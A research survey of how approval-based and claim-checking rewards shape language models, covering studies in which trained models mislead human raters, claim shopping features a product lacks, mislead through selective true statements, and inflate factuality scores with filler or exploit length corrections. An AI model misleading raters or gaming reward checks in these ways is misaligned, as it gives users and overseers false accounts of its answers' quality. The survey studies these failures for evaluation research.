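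The programming run is a more direct warning because its reward did not depend on comments, layout or a confident explanation. The reward came from two tests, each checking a single claim, that the program gives the right output for a certain input. The model still learned to write wrong programs that people approved. This was not a test of a style-neutral rating, because the reward was far cruder than a serious claim checker and replaced the human rating. But it does show that removing style from a score gives little protection when the remaining checks are few and easy.

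### Rewarding accuracy

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the accurate reward, which the reading model earned only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every APPS test. In a smaller human evaluation of 160 questions, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters' approval of wrong outputs increased much less than under the proxy rewards.

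After this training, the reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often marked themselves unsure. That makes sense, because the accurate reward ignored the arguments. Whether reinforcement learning makes a model more persuasive therefore depends on what is rewarded. The proxy rewards had left room for persuasive mistakes, and the accurate reward removed most of it.

Claim checking is meant to come closer to the accurate reward. This control compared one choice with a known answer or ran a full set of tests, but most checkers have neither, and both are rarely available for a shopper's question.

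### A reading reward without the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that they were trying to build on this work when they found serious problems in its code. During training, the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two choices and the model's argument, but not the story. They could judge whether an argument sounded plausible but could not check it against the text.

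The policy also usually lacked the information it needed, because the code cut the stories to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened versions didn't contain enough to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time. It usually had no way to find the right answer, but it could still earn reward by making its guess sound good, since wrong answers weren't penalized.

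They then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model. They also switched to a newer Llama model with room for the text and asked it to reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they kept the other changes but hid the story from the reward model and shortened the policy's copy again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story.

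Chandna and colleagues report no reward hacking in that last run, but they define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls. The reward rose and accuracy hardly moved. That would still be a bad sign for a rating protocol, because the policy would be getting higher scores without giving better answers.

Their corrected prompts also describe an automatic check that marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word, with instructions for the reward model to distrust any others. This simple form of claim checking would expose the invented quotation about open-access journals. The experiment doesn't isolate the check's effect, so it doesn't show whether the check caused the improvement.

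Wen and colleagues told the reviewers that they left the information out deliberately, because hurried human raters can't check long texts either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentioned this choice, and that judges in the earlier work it drew on had other aids. Chandna and colleagues are right that the setup didn't represent ordinary training well, since a developer who wanted correct answers about a story would normally supply the story.

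Some of the original result still holds after their review, although the review changes its likely cause. The reviewers did not repeat the human study, rerun the task-specific reward or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming prompts were cut short, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code, so the tangled programs may partly reflect the setup. But the people who judged the reading answers had the passage, and the trained model still misled them more often.

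The reading result is best understood as evidence about reward models that have no access to the source. This is narrower than the original paper's claim, but it is directly relevant to neutral rewriting, because a judge who receives a plainly worded answer and nothing to check it against is in much the same position.

### An assistant that sells what the shopper wants to hear

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues studied approval training in a simulated shop. The shop and the trained models come from an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A shopper needs a particular feature, such as a HEPA filter in a vacuum cleaner, and sees three products with their prices. The assistant also sees a table of eight features for each product, with some entries marked as unspecified.

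In this experiment, Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper and chose the conversation it preferred from each pair. Its choices supplied 10,000 comparisons for training Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b assistants. The results therefore show the effects of training on a simulated shopper's approval, and training on human shoppers' approval may have different effects.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues made three versions of the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios, with the wanted feature present, absent or unspecified. When the feature was absent, the Llama-3 assistant claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When the feature was unspecified, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The Llama-2 assistant changed in much the same way.

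In a microwave example, the shopper required a quick-start button. Before training, the assistant noted that the product table did not specify one for the cheapest oven. After training, it said that all three ovens had the button and recommended the cheapest. A neutral rewrite would preserve that claim, but a claim checker with the product table would find no support for it. A good checker could therefore catch this part of what the assistant learned from training on approval.

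### The Bullshit Index

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. To measure this, Liang and colleagues compare what a model claims with what it appears to believe. They ask it a multiple-choice question about the product and take the probability it gives to "yes" as its belief $p$. A judge model then reads its answer to the shopper and records the explicit claim $y$ as 1 for true or 0 for false. The index is

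$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \sqrt{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between beliefs and claims, $m_1$ is the average belief for claims of "true", $m_0$ is the average belief for claims of "false", $s$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of claims that are "true". The index is near 0 when claims closely follow beliefs and near 1 when claims hardly depend on beliefs.

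Suppose an assistant sells 100 watches. It gives half of them a 0.9 chance of being safe for swimming and the other half a 0.1 chance. If it calls only the first half safe, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it also calls 30 of the other watches safe, $q$ is 0.8, its average belief is 0.6 for the watches it calls safe and 0.1 for the rest, and $s$ is 0.4. The correlation falls to 0.5, and the index rises to 0.5.

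Approval training raised the index by 0.285 in the shopping experiment (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that training weakened the assistant's tendency to report its beliefs about the products, without making those beliefs more confused. They acknowledge that the probability of a single token is an imperfect measure of belief.

The index also fails to detect systematic lying. An assistant whose claims consistently reversed its beliefs would score near 0, so the sign of the correlation has to be checked separately. For neutralized ratings, the more important limit is that the index counts only explicit claims. An assistant that mentions a watch's 30-metre rating but never says the watch is safe for swimming has made no false claim for the index to record.

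### Which kinds of misleading hurt shoppers

Liang and colleagues therefore also used a judge model, o3-mini, to look for the four kinds of misleading text in their scheme: empty rhetoric, weasel words, paltering and unverified claims. All four became more common in the shopping advice after training, while the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose above 80%.

They then estimated how much each kind cost the shopper. In the *RLHS* setup, a shopper who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature gets −1. A suitable purchase earns the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scores 1. The estimate comes from the regression

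$$\text{utility} = a + b_1 E + b_2 W + b_3 P + b_4 U + \text{error}$$

where $E$, $W$, $P$ and $U$ record whether the judge found empty rhetoric, weasel words, paltering or unverified claims in a conversation. Each coefficient estimates the change in utility when one of them is present and the other three stay the same.

| Kind of misleading | Increase in the shop after training | Coefficient before | Coefficient after |
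|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Before training, paltering and unverified claims did similar damage. Afterwards, paltering was clearly the most damaging, with an estimated effect of −0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1. Neither empty rhetoric nor weasel words had a significant negative effect in the trained model.

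A neutral rewrite is best suited to empty praise and vague language, the two kinds that did little measurable harm. It can delete the praise and at least make the vagueness easier to notice. But removing weasel words can introduce errors. In one example, the trained assistant told a shopper that two televisions "might" have HDR, a feature that improves contrast, when the table had no information about it. A rewriter that deleted the "might" would itself be making a false statement.

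Claim checking would cover most unverified claims, but paltering, or misleading with true statements, would escape both protocols. In the vacuum cleaner example, the shopper required a HEPA filter. The table listed one for a $302 model but didn't specify whether a $268 model had one. The trained assistant promoted the $268 model as the cheapest that "may" meet the requirement, adding that it was corded and bagless. It described the $302 model as a bit more expensive, without mentioning that this was the one with the filter.

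The claims about the price, the cord and the missing bag would all pass a check against the table. Nothing in the table supports the assistant's claim that the cheaper model was popular with customers, but a policy could drop that sentence and keep the rest. To catch the omission, a rater would have to ask whether the answer told the shopper which products had a HEPA filter.

The same example shows that the labels overlap, since it illustrates paltering but also contains a vague "may" and an unsupported claim about popularity. The regression is meant to separate the effects of these labels, which is hard when they occur together. Misleading statements also weren't assigned at random, so the coefficients may partly reflect other differences between conversations. For example, the paltering answers may also have been the ones that pushed hardest for a purchase.

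### How far to trust the judge's labels

Liang and colleagues checked o3-mini's labels against the judgments of 1,200 people. They took 30 conversations from BullshitEval, a separate set of 2,400 scenarios they had written, and had ten people judge each conversation for each kind of misleading text. The model's labels matched the majority on 90% of conversations for unverified claims and 83.3% for weasel words, but only 70% for paltering and for empty rhetoric.

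The people also disagreed heavily with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.11 for paltering and at most 0.18 for any category. The judge always agreed with the people when at least 80% of them agreed with one another, but those were the easy cases.

Part of the problem may be that participants saw only the shopper's question and the assistant's reply. Paltering depends on what the assistant left out, and people who don't know the hidden facts can hardly tell that something is missing. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence against the judge, though it is fairly good evidence that ordinary raters would struggle to penalize paltering.

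In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's reasoning and agreed with its labels 89% to 96% of the time. Liang and colleagues admit that the reasoning probably influenced participants. Both studies used BullshitEval conversations, so neither checked the labels in the shopping task, where the paltering result comes from.

The rise in false product claims is better supported, because a judge only has to check whether the assistant said a product had the feature and compare that with the table. The finding that paltering became the most harmful kind depends on much less reliable labels. It is plausible and important, but someone should repeat it with human annotators who can see the product tables.

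The increases were also much smaller outside the shop. On BullshitEval, paltering rose by 7.9% and unverified claims by 9.4%. On a set of political questions, these rose by 4.1% and 4.2%, while weasel words rose by 9.8%. Approval training may teach different forms of misleading language in different settings, and misleading claims about products were unusually effective at winning approval in the shop.

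### Letting the shopper find out before rating

In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues also tested a remedy they call hindsight feedback, which does not change the wording. The simulated shopper chooses a product and learns whether it has the required feature before rating the conversation. A shopper who rates the conversation as soon as it ends has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess.

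With immediate feedback, the Llama-2 assistant's satisfaction ratings rose during PPO training while the shopper's utility fell below zero. Both rose with hindsight feedback. The assistant could still be charming, but that couldn't change whether a vacuum cleaner had a filter.

Liang and colleagues then tested two Llama-3 assistants on 200 people, one trained on immediate feedback and the other trained with hindsight. At the end of the conversation, participants rated them almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether their product had the feature, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. Average utility was −0.16 for the assistant trained on immediate feedback and 0.43 for the one trained with hindsight. The study did not include an untrained assistant, so it can't show by itself that training on immediate feedback made shoppers worse off. It does confirm with real people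 that two assistants can get similar approval at the end of a conversation and still differ greatly in usefulness.

Hindsight feedback, the full story and the accurate reward all tied the reward more closely to facts that the model's wording could not change. Each did better than plain approval in its own experiment, without any style normalization. This suggests that what a rater knows may matter more than how an answer is worded, although none of the experiments compared the two directly.

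The two lines of work show that approval training can increase misleading content even when stylistic tricks are available. Unsupported product features and convenient omissions evidently appeared in the models' samples often enough for training to reinforce them, which weakens the hope that such content is too rare for training to find. But neither Wen and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues trained a model on neutralized ratings, so we can't tell from their results whether removing style from the score would have made this content more or less common.

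## Correcting ratings for length, formatting and tone

The simplest protocols for neutralizing presentation leave the answer unchanged and adjust its score afterwards. A well-documented example is AlpacaEval, an automatic test of how well models follow instructions. A model answers 805 requests, a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is the model's average chance of winning. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline.

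*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that changing the prompt was enough to shift that score. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers, 50% by default, fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

### Setting the length difference to zero

Dubois and colleagues' correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

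$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left((\theta_m-\theta_b) + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_m-\ell_b)}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $m$ is the model under test and $b$ is the baseline. A model's general strength is $\theta$, and the length of its answer is $\ell$. The difficulty of request $x$ is $\gamma_x$, and $\psi$ sets how much that difficulty affects each model. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, further padding hardly changes the prediction. To correct the score, Dubois and colleagues remove the length term and average the resulting predictions over all 805 requests.

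The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave answers a little over half as long as the baseline's and won 15.8% of comparisons, which is $\ln(0.158/0.842) = -1.67$ in log-odds. Correcting for length raised its win rate to 30.2%, or −0.84, and moved it up 20 places on the leaderboard. Brevity therefore accounted for roughly half of the model's deficit, though this is approximate because both win rates are averages over many requests.

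Correcting for length lowered the scores of several open models that gave long answers. A Mistral model tuned by Snorkel fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Developers of open models could use AlpacaEval as a target during development, and Dubois and colleagues think the pattern is consistent with some of them having exploited its bias toward long answers.

After the correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was asked for concise or detailed answers. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That is a good result for a test meant to predict human votes, but Arena's voters like long answers too, so a score can match their votes more closely without measuring accuracy any better.

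### Correcting human votes

Arena's style control applies the same idea to votes. For each feature $f$, such as length, LMSYS used the relative difference between the two answers,

$$\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}$$

and then standardized it. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and tiny between answers of 500 and 520. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while the largest of the three markdown coefficients was 0.031. If two models are equally strong and format their answers alike, an answer one standard deviation longer on this measure has odds of $e^{0.249}$ to 1, or a 56% chance of winning.

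That modest advantage, together with formatting, was enough to reorder the leaderboard in August 2024:

| Model | Uncorrected rank | Length corrected | Markdown corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The regression contains no measure of accuracy, so it can't be used to check whether the new ranking is closer to the truth. It also can't reliably separate the effects of features that occur together. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when LMSYS left length out and fell to 0.031 when they included it, because long answers tend to contain more lists. Style can also be correlated with the quality of the content. LMSYS mention step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better. A correction for length would then remove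 some credit that the answer deserved.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on comparisons that users make during ordinary chats. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Correcting for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. But Scale AI also found that Claude models did better on hard prompts with such reasoning than without it, so the correction may have removed some credit that the model deserved.

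Tone mattered less than the raw votes suggest. In Arena's sentiment analysis, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But once the regression accounted for which model wrote the answer, its length and how heavily it was formatted, the coefficient was only 0.029 for very positive tone and −0.026 for neutral tone, compared with 0.238 for length. LMArena reported that the coefficient for emoji was practically zero.

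### Did developers move to uncorrected features?

The best-known case of a developer tuning a model for Arena's voters came in April 2025, eight months after style control appeared. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which took second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes how the public release lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies of the leaderboard version. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

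The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental model dropped to fifth with style control turned on. LMArena also names it among the models that did worse when the regression controlled for tone and emoji as well as length and formatting.

This shows a developer optimizing for votes, but not necessarily working around the correction. Style control was an optional view, so length and formatting still helped on the uncorrected ranking. The emoji probably won few votes by themselves. Fifth place might reflect charm that the regression didn't measure, or good answers. Finding out which would require checking the content of the winning answers, and a regression on style features doesn't do that.

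### How much style still sways judge models

Developers increasingly use judge models in place of human voters, and formatting can sway these models even more than it sways people. In the 2026 study *Judging the Judges*, human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time. The study measures a judge model's bias as the share of matched pairs where it prefers markdown minus the share where it prefers plain text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, which would mean choosing markdown 88% of the time if there were no ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3 0.40. Only GPT-4o came close to neutral, at 0.10. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may differ.

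The study compared a plain judging prompt with eight alternatives, including scoring rubrics, majority votes and showing each pair in both orders. Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced markdown bias the most, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but the bias remained strong in both judges.

Combining step-by-step analysis, a rubric and both answer orders raised Claude's agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5% on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions. But Claude's markdown bias also rose slightly, to 0.73. A judge can agree with people more often without becoming less sensitive to formatting, so developers shouldn't use agreement as a measure of neutrality. A judge's approval isn't a safe measure of progress either. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that judge models' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures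 of alignment.

*Judging the Judges* recommends either putting answers into a common format before judging or telling judges to disregard formatting. None of the strategies it tested put answers into a common format, so it bases that suggestion on the size of the bias rather than on a test of the remedy.

*Beyond the Surface* tested restyling, but only for its effect on judges' preference for their own answers. It measured this bias as the gap between the win rate a judge gave its own answers and the win rate other strong models gave them. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both answers in the same "attractive" style. A large Llama model's bias fell from 3.3% to 1.4%, so about two-fifths of it remained, as it did for the small Llama model described earlier. The only other style tested was humour, which is no more neutral, so a plain rewrite might do better.

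*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a better view of how style and substance compete. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to turn 600 ideas from machine learning conference papers into 15 variants each. Some variants changed only the presentation, for example by adding grand claims about the future. Others removed the substance, introduced a flaw in the logic or added useful information.

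Ji and colleagues then trained a small module to help the judge. The module labels the style of a text, estimates how far the text departs from neutral writing, and gives the judge an instruction, such as not to reward elaborate rhetoric. The judge still reads the original text.

| Measure | Judge alone | Judge with style labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average score change caused by style | 0.566 | 0.501 |
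| Stronger substance scored higher | 50.4% | 75.9% |
| Plain strong idea beat a weak one in persuasive packaging | 55.4% | 89.9% |

The first measure is the average absolute difference between the scores of a restyled idea and a simple paraphrase. (The published formula also subtracts the score of a plain version from both, but those terms cancel.) Because the measure uses absolute differences, it also counts random variation in the scores as bias, so even a fair judge would rarely reach zero. The second measure counts ties as failures, so 50.4% is not necessarily as bad as guessing.

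The labels made the judge much better at recognizing substance but reduced its sensitivity to style by only about a tenth. This is encouraging for rating, where it matters most that the better idea scores higher. But all the variants came from a fixed set. A policy trained against this judge could drift towards styles that the module mislabels, or towards empty ideas that are harder to spot than the deliberately hollow variants.

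### Reward models that ignore style

Developers can also try to remove the effect of style from the reward model. Dubois and colleagues describe earlier work in which a reward model learns to predict an answer's length alongside its quality, so that developers can separate the two. Other researchers extended the idea to direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model.

Removing the effect of length from a reward does not address the content of the added text. In the watch answer, a warning against swimming and an invented pool trial each add a sentence, and a reward that ignores length must still distinguish between them.

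Pairs of answers that differ only in markup offer a way to target formatting more precisely. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in markdown and then remove only the markup. They ran both versions through a reward model and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find the features that consistently responded to markdown. They then switched off the ten strongest whenever the reward model scored an answer, which requires no retraining.

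They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in different styles. The averages across the six models were:

| Which answer has the richer formatting | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| The incorrect one | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The edit mainly reduced how much formatting helped or hindered the models, as intended, and lowered accuracy only slightly when the formatting was equal. But a model that ignored presentation should do about equally well in all three rows, and the gap between the first and last rows shrank only from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70% of it remained. When the wrong answer looked better, the edited models did only slightly better than chance.

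A stronger correction can reverse the bias. Sun and colleagues also subtracted the average difference between markdown and plain text from a model's internal activity. One reward model then apparently started to favour plain text. Its accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% when the correct answer had the richer formatting, and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% when the incorrect answer did.

Removing the bias can also remove useful judgement. Sun and colleagues switched off features in one reward model that they had found in another, and its accuracy on equally formatted pairs fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. The features evidently helped it judge something besides markdown.

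The matched pairs have the same wording, so training on them can't make a reward model ignore a confident tone or a misleading selection of facts. Sun and colleagues found that a similar edit worked against added politeness, so the method can cover other features with the right pairs. But the two answers in a pair for paltering would have to include different facts, so they would no longer have the same content.

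### Optimizing against a corrected score

All these tests use existing answers. In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues don't train a policy against the edited reward models, and Dubois and colleagues leave it to others to use their correction in training. So neither study shows which other features would increase if a model were trained against the corrected scores.

Lamparth and colleagues' experiment is still the clearest measurement of another feature growing, but it used a length penalty rather than a neutral correction. Many works in their survey reported better answers after a correction. Few researchers have measured whether corrections also make selective or invented content more common.

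Dubois and colleagues exploited their own correction without training a model. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The shortened set had a raw win rate of 3.7%. Because the short answers almost always lost and the long ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length. It predicted that the model would win 25.9% of the time if its answers were as long as the baseline's, and that became its corrected win rate.

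Dubois and colleagues responded by penalizing large values of $\phi$, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before it attributes them to length. The manipulated score fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score. The same attack raised the score by 40.8 points under a simpler correction, which averages the results for longer and shorter answers separately.

This attack works because the regression is fitted to the manipulated answers, and a training run would not reproduce it exactly. If a developer estimated the effect of length once and subtracted it from every reward, the policy could not change the estimate, though the estimate might become outdated as the policy changed. If the developer kept updating the estimate on the policy's latest answers, the policy could raise the reward for its other answers by giving short non-answers to hard questions.

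*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating how length affects a model's win rate requires both long and short answers from that model, which AlpacaEval does not check for. The paper suggests that this condition may have failed in one of its own experiments, making the corrected win rates inaccurate. Hard training can easily cause the same problem, because if a policy ends up giving only long answers, the win rate of its short ones has to be extrapolated.

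### The missing test of rewriting

In a direct test, a rewriter would put each of the policy's answers into a neutral style, a rater would score only the rewritten text, and the policy would receive that score as its reward. No one seems to have published such a training run, although a company may have done one privately or an obscure paper may contain one. There is therefore no direct experimental evidence that neutral rewriting pushes a policy towards persuading through content instead of style, or that it makes the policy more accurate.

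Lamparth and colleagues prove that better results on stored answers can't fill this gap. With rewriting, the policy can also learn to exploit the rewriter's mistakes.

Suppose the watch assistant writes that the watch was "tested with swimmers in mind", a phrase vague enough to be true of almost any test. A careless rewriter might turn it into "The watch was tested for swimming", and the rater would reward a definite claim that the assistant never made. Other vague phrases would gain less from rewriting. Over thousands of answers, training would reinforce the phrases that the rewriter improves most, and shoppers would see those phrases in their original form.

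The starting policy may produce such phrases too rarely for an ordinary test to detect, so researchers should keep both the original and the rewritten version of every answer. If the rewritten text becomes more accurate while the original becomes more evasive, ratings will show an improvement that readers don't get.

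## Reinforcement learning against a claim-by-claim factuality score

No published training run has used neutral rewriting, but several have used claim decomposition. In the closest test, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, using an automatic claim checker's score for each answer. They also varied the reward, which shows how it affected the model's behaviour. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an attempt to replicate this method and four others.

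### Three claim checkers

FActScore, the oldest of the three checkers these experiments use, splits a text into short "atomic" facts and compares each one with Wikipedia. It was built around biographies and extracts every statement, including those that can't be checked. SAFE uses Google Search, and adds steps to resolve vague references and drop claims judged not worth checking. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses the neighbouring sentences to resolve pronouns. Song and colleagues showed three raters claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore, and the raters preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements.

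SAFE's relevance check also threw out verifiable claims. VeriScore has no relevance check, so it takes less compute to run, but it gives full credit to true claims about the wrong subject.

The score also depends on how the checker splits sentences into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) ran several splitting methods on the same biographies and got different FActScores. Song and colleagues give an example where SAFE split too finely, extracting four claims about Longwood House, namely that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. If the reward depends on the number of supported claims, a policy gains by writing sentences that split this way.

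Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how easily a model can inflate such a score. Repeating "Biden is a human" ten times in a biography would earn perfect precision. Models that they tuned to produce obvious or repetitive text could exceed 80% precision without providing any substantial knowledge. Their remedy filters the claims before anyone checks them. It never keeps two claims if one implies the other, and it gives each claim $c$ the weight

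$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H} \left[-\log p(c \mid h)\right]$$

where $H$ is a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". A claim that follows from one of them has a weight near zero. The filter deals well with repetition and trivia. But a fact about immigration law in a lawyer's biography is neither repetitive nor trivial, so it would survive unless the developer also switched on an optional relevance weight.

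### The reward

For an answer with $T$ claims, of which $F$ have support, Chen and colleagues' reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{judged better than a reference answer}]$$

The first term is almost precision. Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero and slightly favours the longer of two equally precise answers. The second term rewards detail, and the third adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to a reference. An answer that lacks the required reasoning and answer sections gets −1.

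The judge in the third term is the model as it was before training. It writes its own answer to the question and then decides whether the policy's answer is better. Its instructions say that it need not focus on factuality, should not try to verify any facts and should ignore length.

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 3,000 questions, using the most precise of ten sampled answers to each. They then ran GRPO for one pass over about 4,000 more questions, with four answers per question. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for this kind of training. Running its steps in parallel cut that to under five seconds.

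The final evaluation used the original VeriScore on six benchmarks, and GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. Using different models to extract and verify claims gives some protection against a policy that exploits one verifier's quirks, but none against filler. A true but irrelevant claim raises precision in the evaluation just as it did in training, so only the GPT-4o comparison could reveal the problem.

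### What filler and invented detail are worth

Suppose an answer has 25 claims and 12 have support. The first term of the reward is then $12/26$, or 0.46.

| Added to the answer | How the checker treats it | First term |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.46 |
| Five filler claims | Supported | 0.55 |
| Five unverifiable specifics | Unsupported | 0.39 |
| Five unverifiable specifics | Never extracted | 0.46 |
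| Five unverifiable specifics | Given the benefit of the doubt | 0.55 |

More generally, adding one claim with probability $p$ of being marked as supported raises the expected first term when

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2} > \frac{F}{T+1}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

The break-even probability is therefore the answer's current score. If 30 of 40 claims are supported, a new claim needs a more than 75% chance of support to be worth adding. For an obscure person about whom the model gets only 5 of 25 claims right, any chance above 20% is enough, so the reward allows more guessing on topics the model knows less about.

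Filler also raises the score most there, because it works by diluting unsupported claims. Five filler claims add 0.09 to the score of the answer in the table, 0.03 for an answer with 30 of 40 claims supported, and less than 0.01 for one with all 25 claims supported.

A plain "I don't know" contains no claims, so the first two terms add nothing to its score. A model that knows little about someone can score much higher by admitting this and then changing the subject. The early answer about the attorney Leon Wildes, described above, did this.

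Whether a model can raise its score by inventing detail depends on how the checker treats claims it can neither confirm nor contradict. Song and colleagues' annotators found far more inconclusive claims than contradicted ones, so a checker that penalized only contradictions would let most doubtful claims through. VeriScore penalizes both kinds, so an invented statistic lowers the score once the checker extracts it.

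The score still misses inventions that the checker doesn't extract. VeriScore skips opinions and advice, and Song and colleagues' annotators objected when SAFE extracted a personal experience ("My grandpa assembled a TV"). In the watch answer, the trial of 214 units is an event, so a checker should extract it. "Regular swimmers will feel completely at ease with this watch" is closer to an opinion and might not be extracted. Training could shift false reassurance from invented events to opinion-like statements without lowering the score, though nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

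Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, treated unsettled claims differently. They sampled claims from a model, checked them against Wikipedia and labelled them as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They trained a small truthfulness model on only the supported and refuted claims, and used it to score new claims during reinforcement learning without any search. The truthfulness model's score for an invented detail therefore depends on how it generalizes from those claims to unsettled ones.

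The results did not show the feared increase in fabricated claims. When the truthfulness score was the only factual reward, precision, measured by a separate check with retrieval, rose from 68.5% to 79.3% on LongFact, whose questions call for several paragraphs, and from 31.4% to 49.2% on Factory, whose questions are harder. But the model also became very cautious. On LongWiki, a third benchmark, recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369, and a judge preferred the trained model's Factory answers to the original model's only 15.3% of the time.

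### What the model learned under each reward

Chen and colleagues trained the model with five versions of their reward. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
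| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, light detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, heavy detail ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Under every version, the model made fewer unsupported claims and more supported ones, which is evidence in favour of claim-by-claim rewards. Earlier factuality training had tended to shorten answers, and a model can easily become precise by saying very little. With the precision reward alone, the number of unsupported claims fell by more than half, and the answers still became more detailed.

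When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the starting model named a false founder, gave a wrong founding date and put the emergency department's visits at over 170,000 a year. The trained model left out the founder and the visitor figure, and described the department as one of the busiest in the city. It also added vague sentences about the hospital adapting to the city's needs. This example suggests that a checker that counts unsettled claims as unsupported can discourage false precision, at least in the kinds of claims it extracts.

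When Chen and colleagues added a small bonus for detail, precision and the number of supported claims both improved, but the answers' win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was much lower. They read the answers and found that the model had inflated both measures with general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. This is the closest any published result comes to showing that a policy raised a claim-by-claim score with filler. However, they did not count the filler, and the win rate may have been lower for other reasons, such as vagueness.

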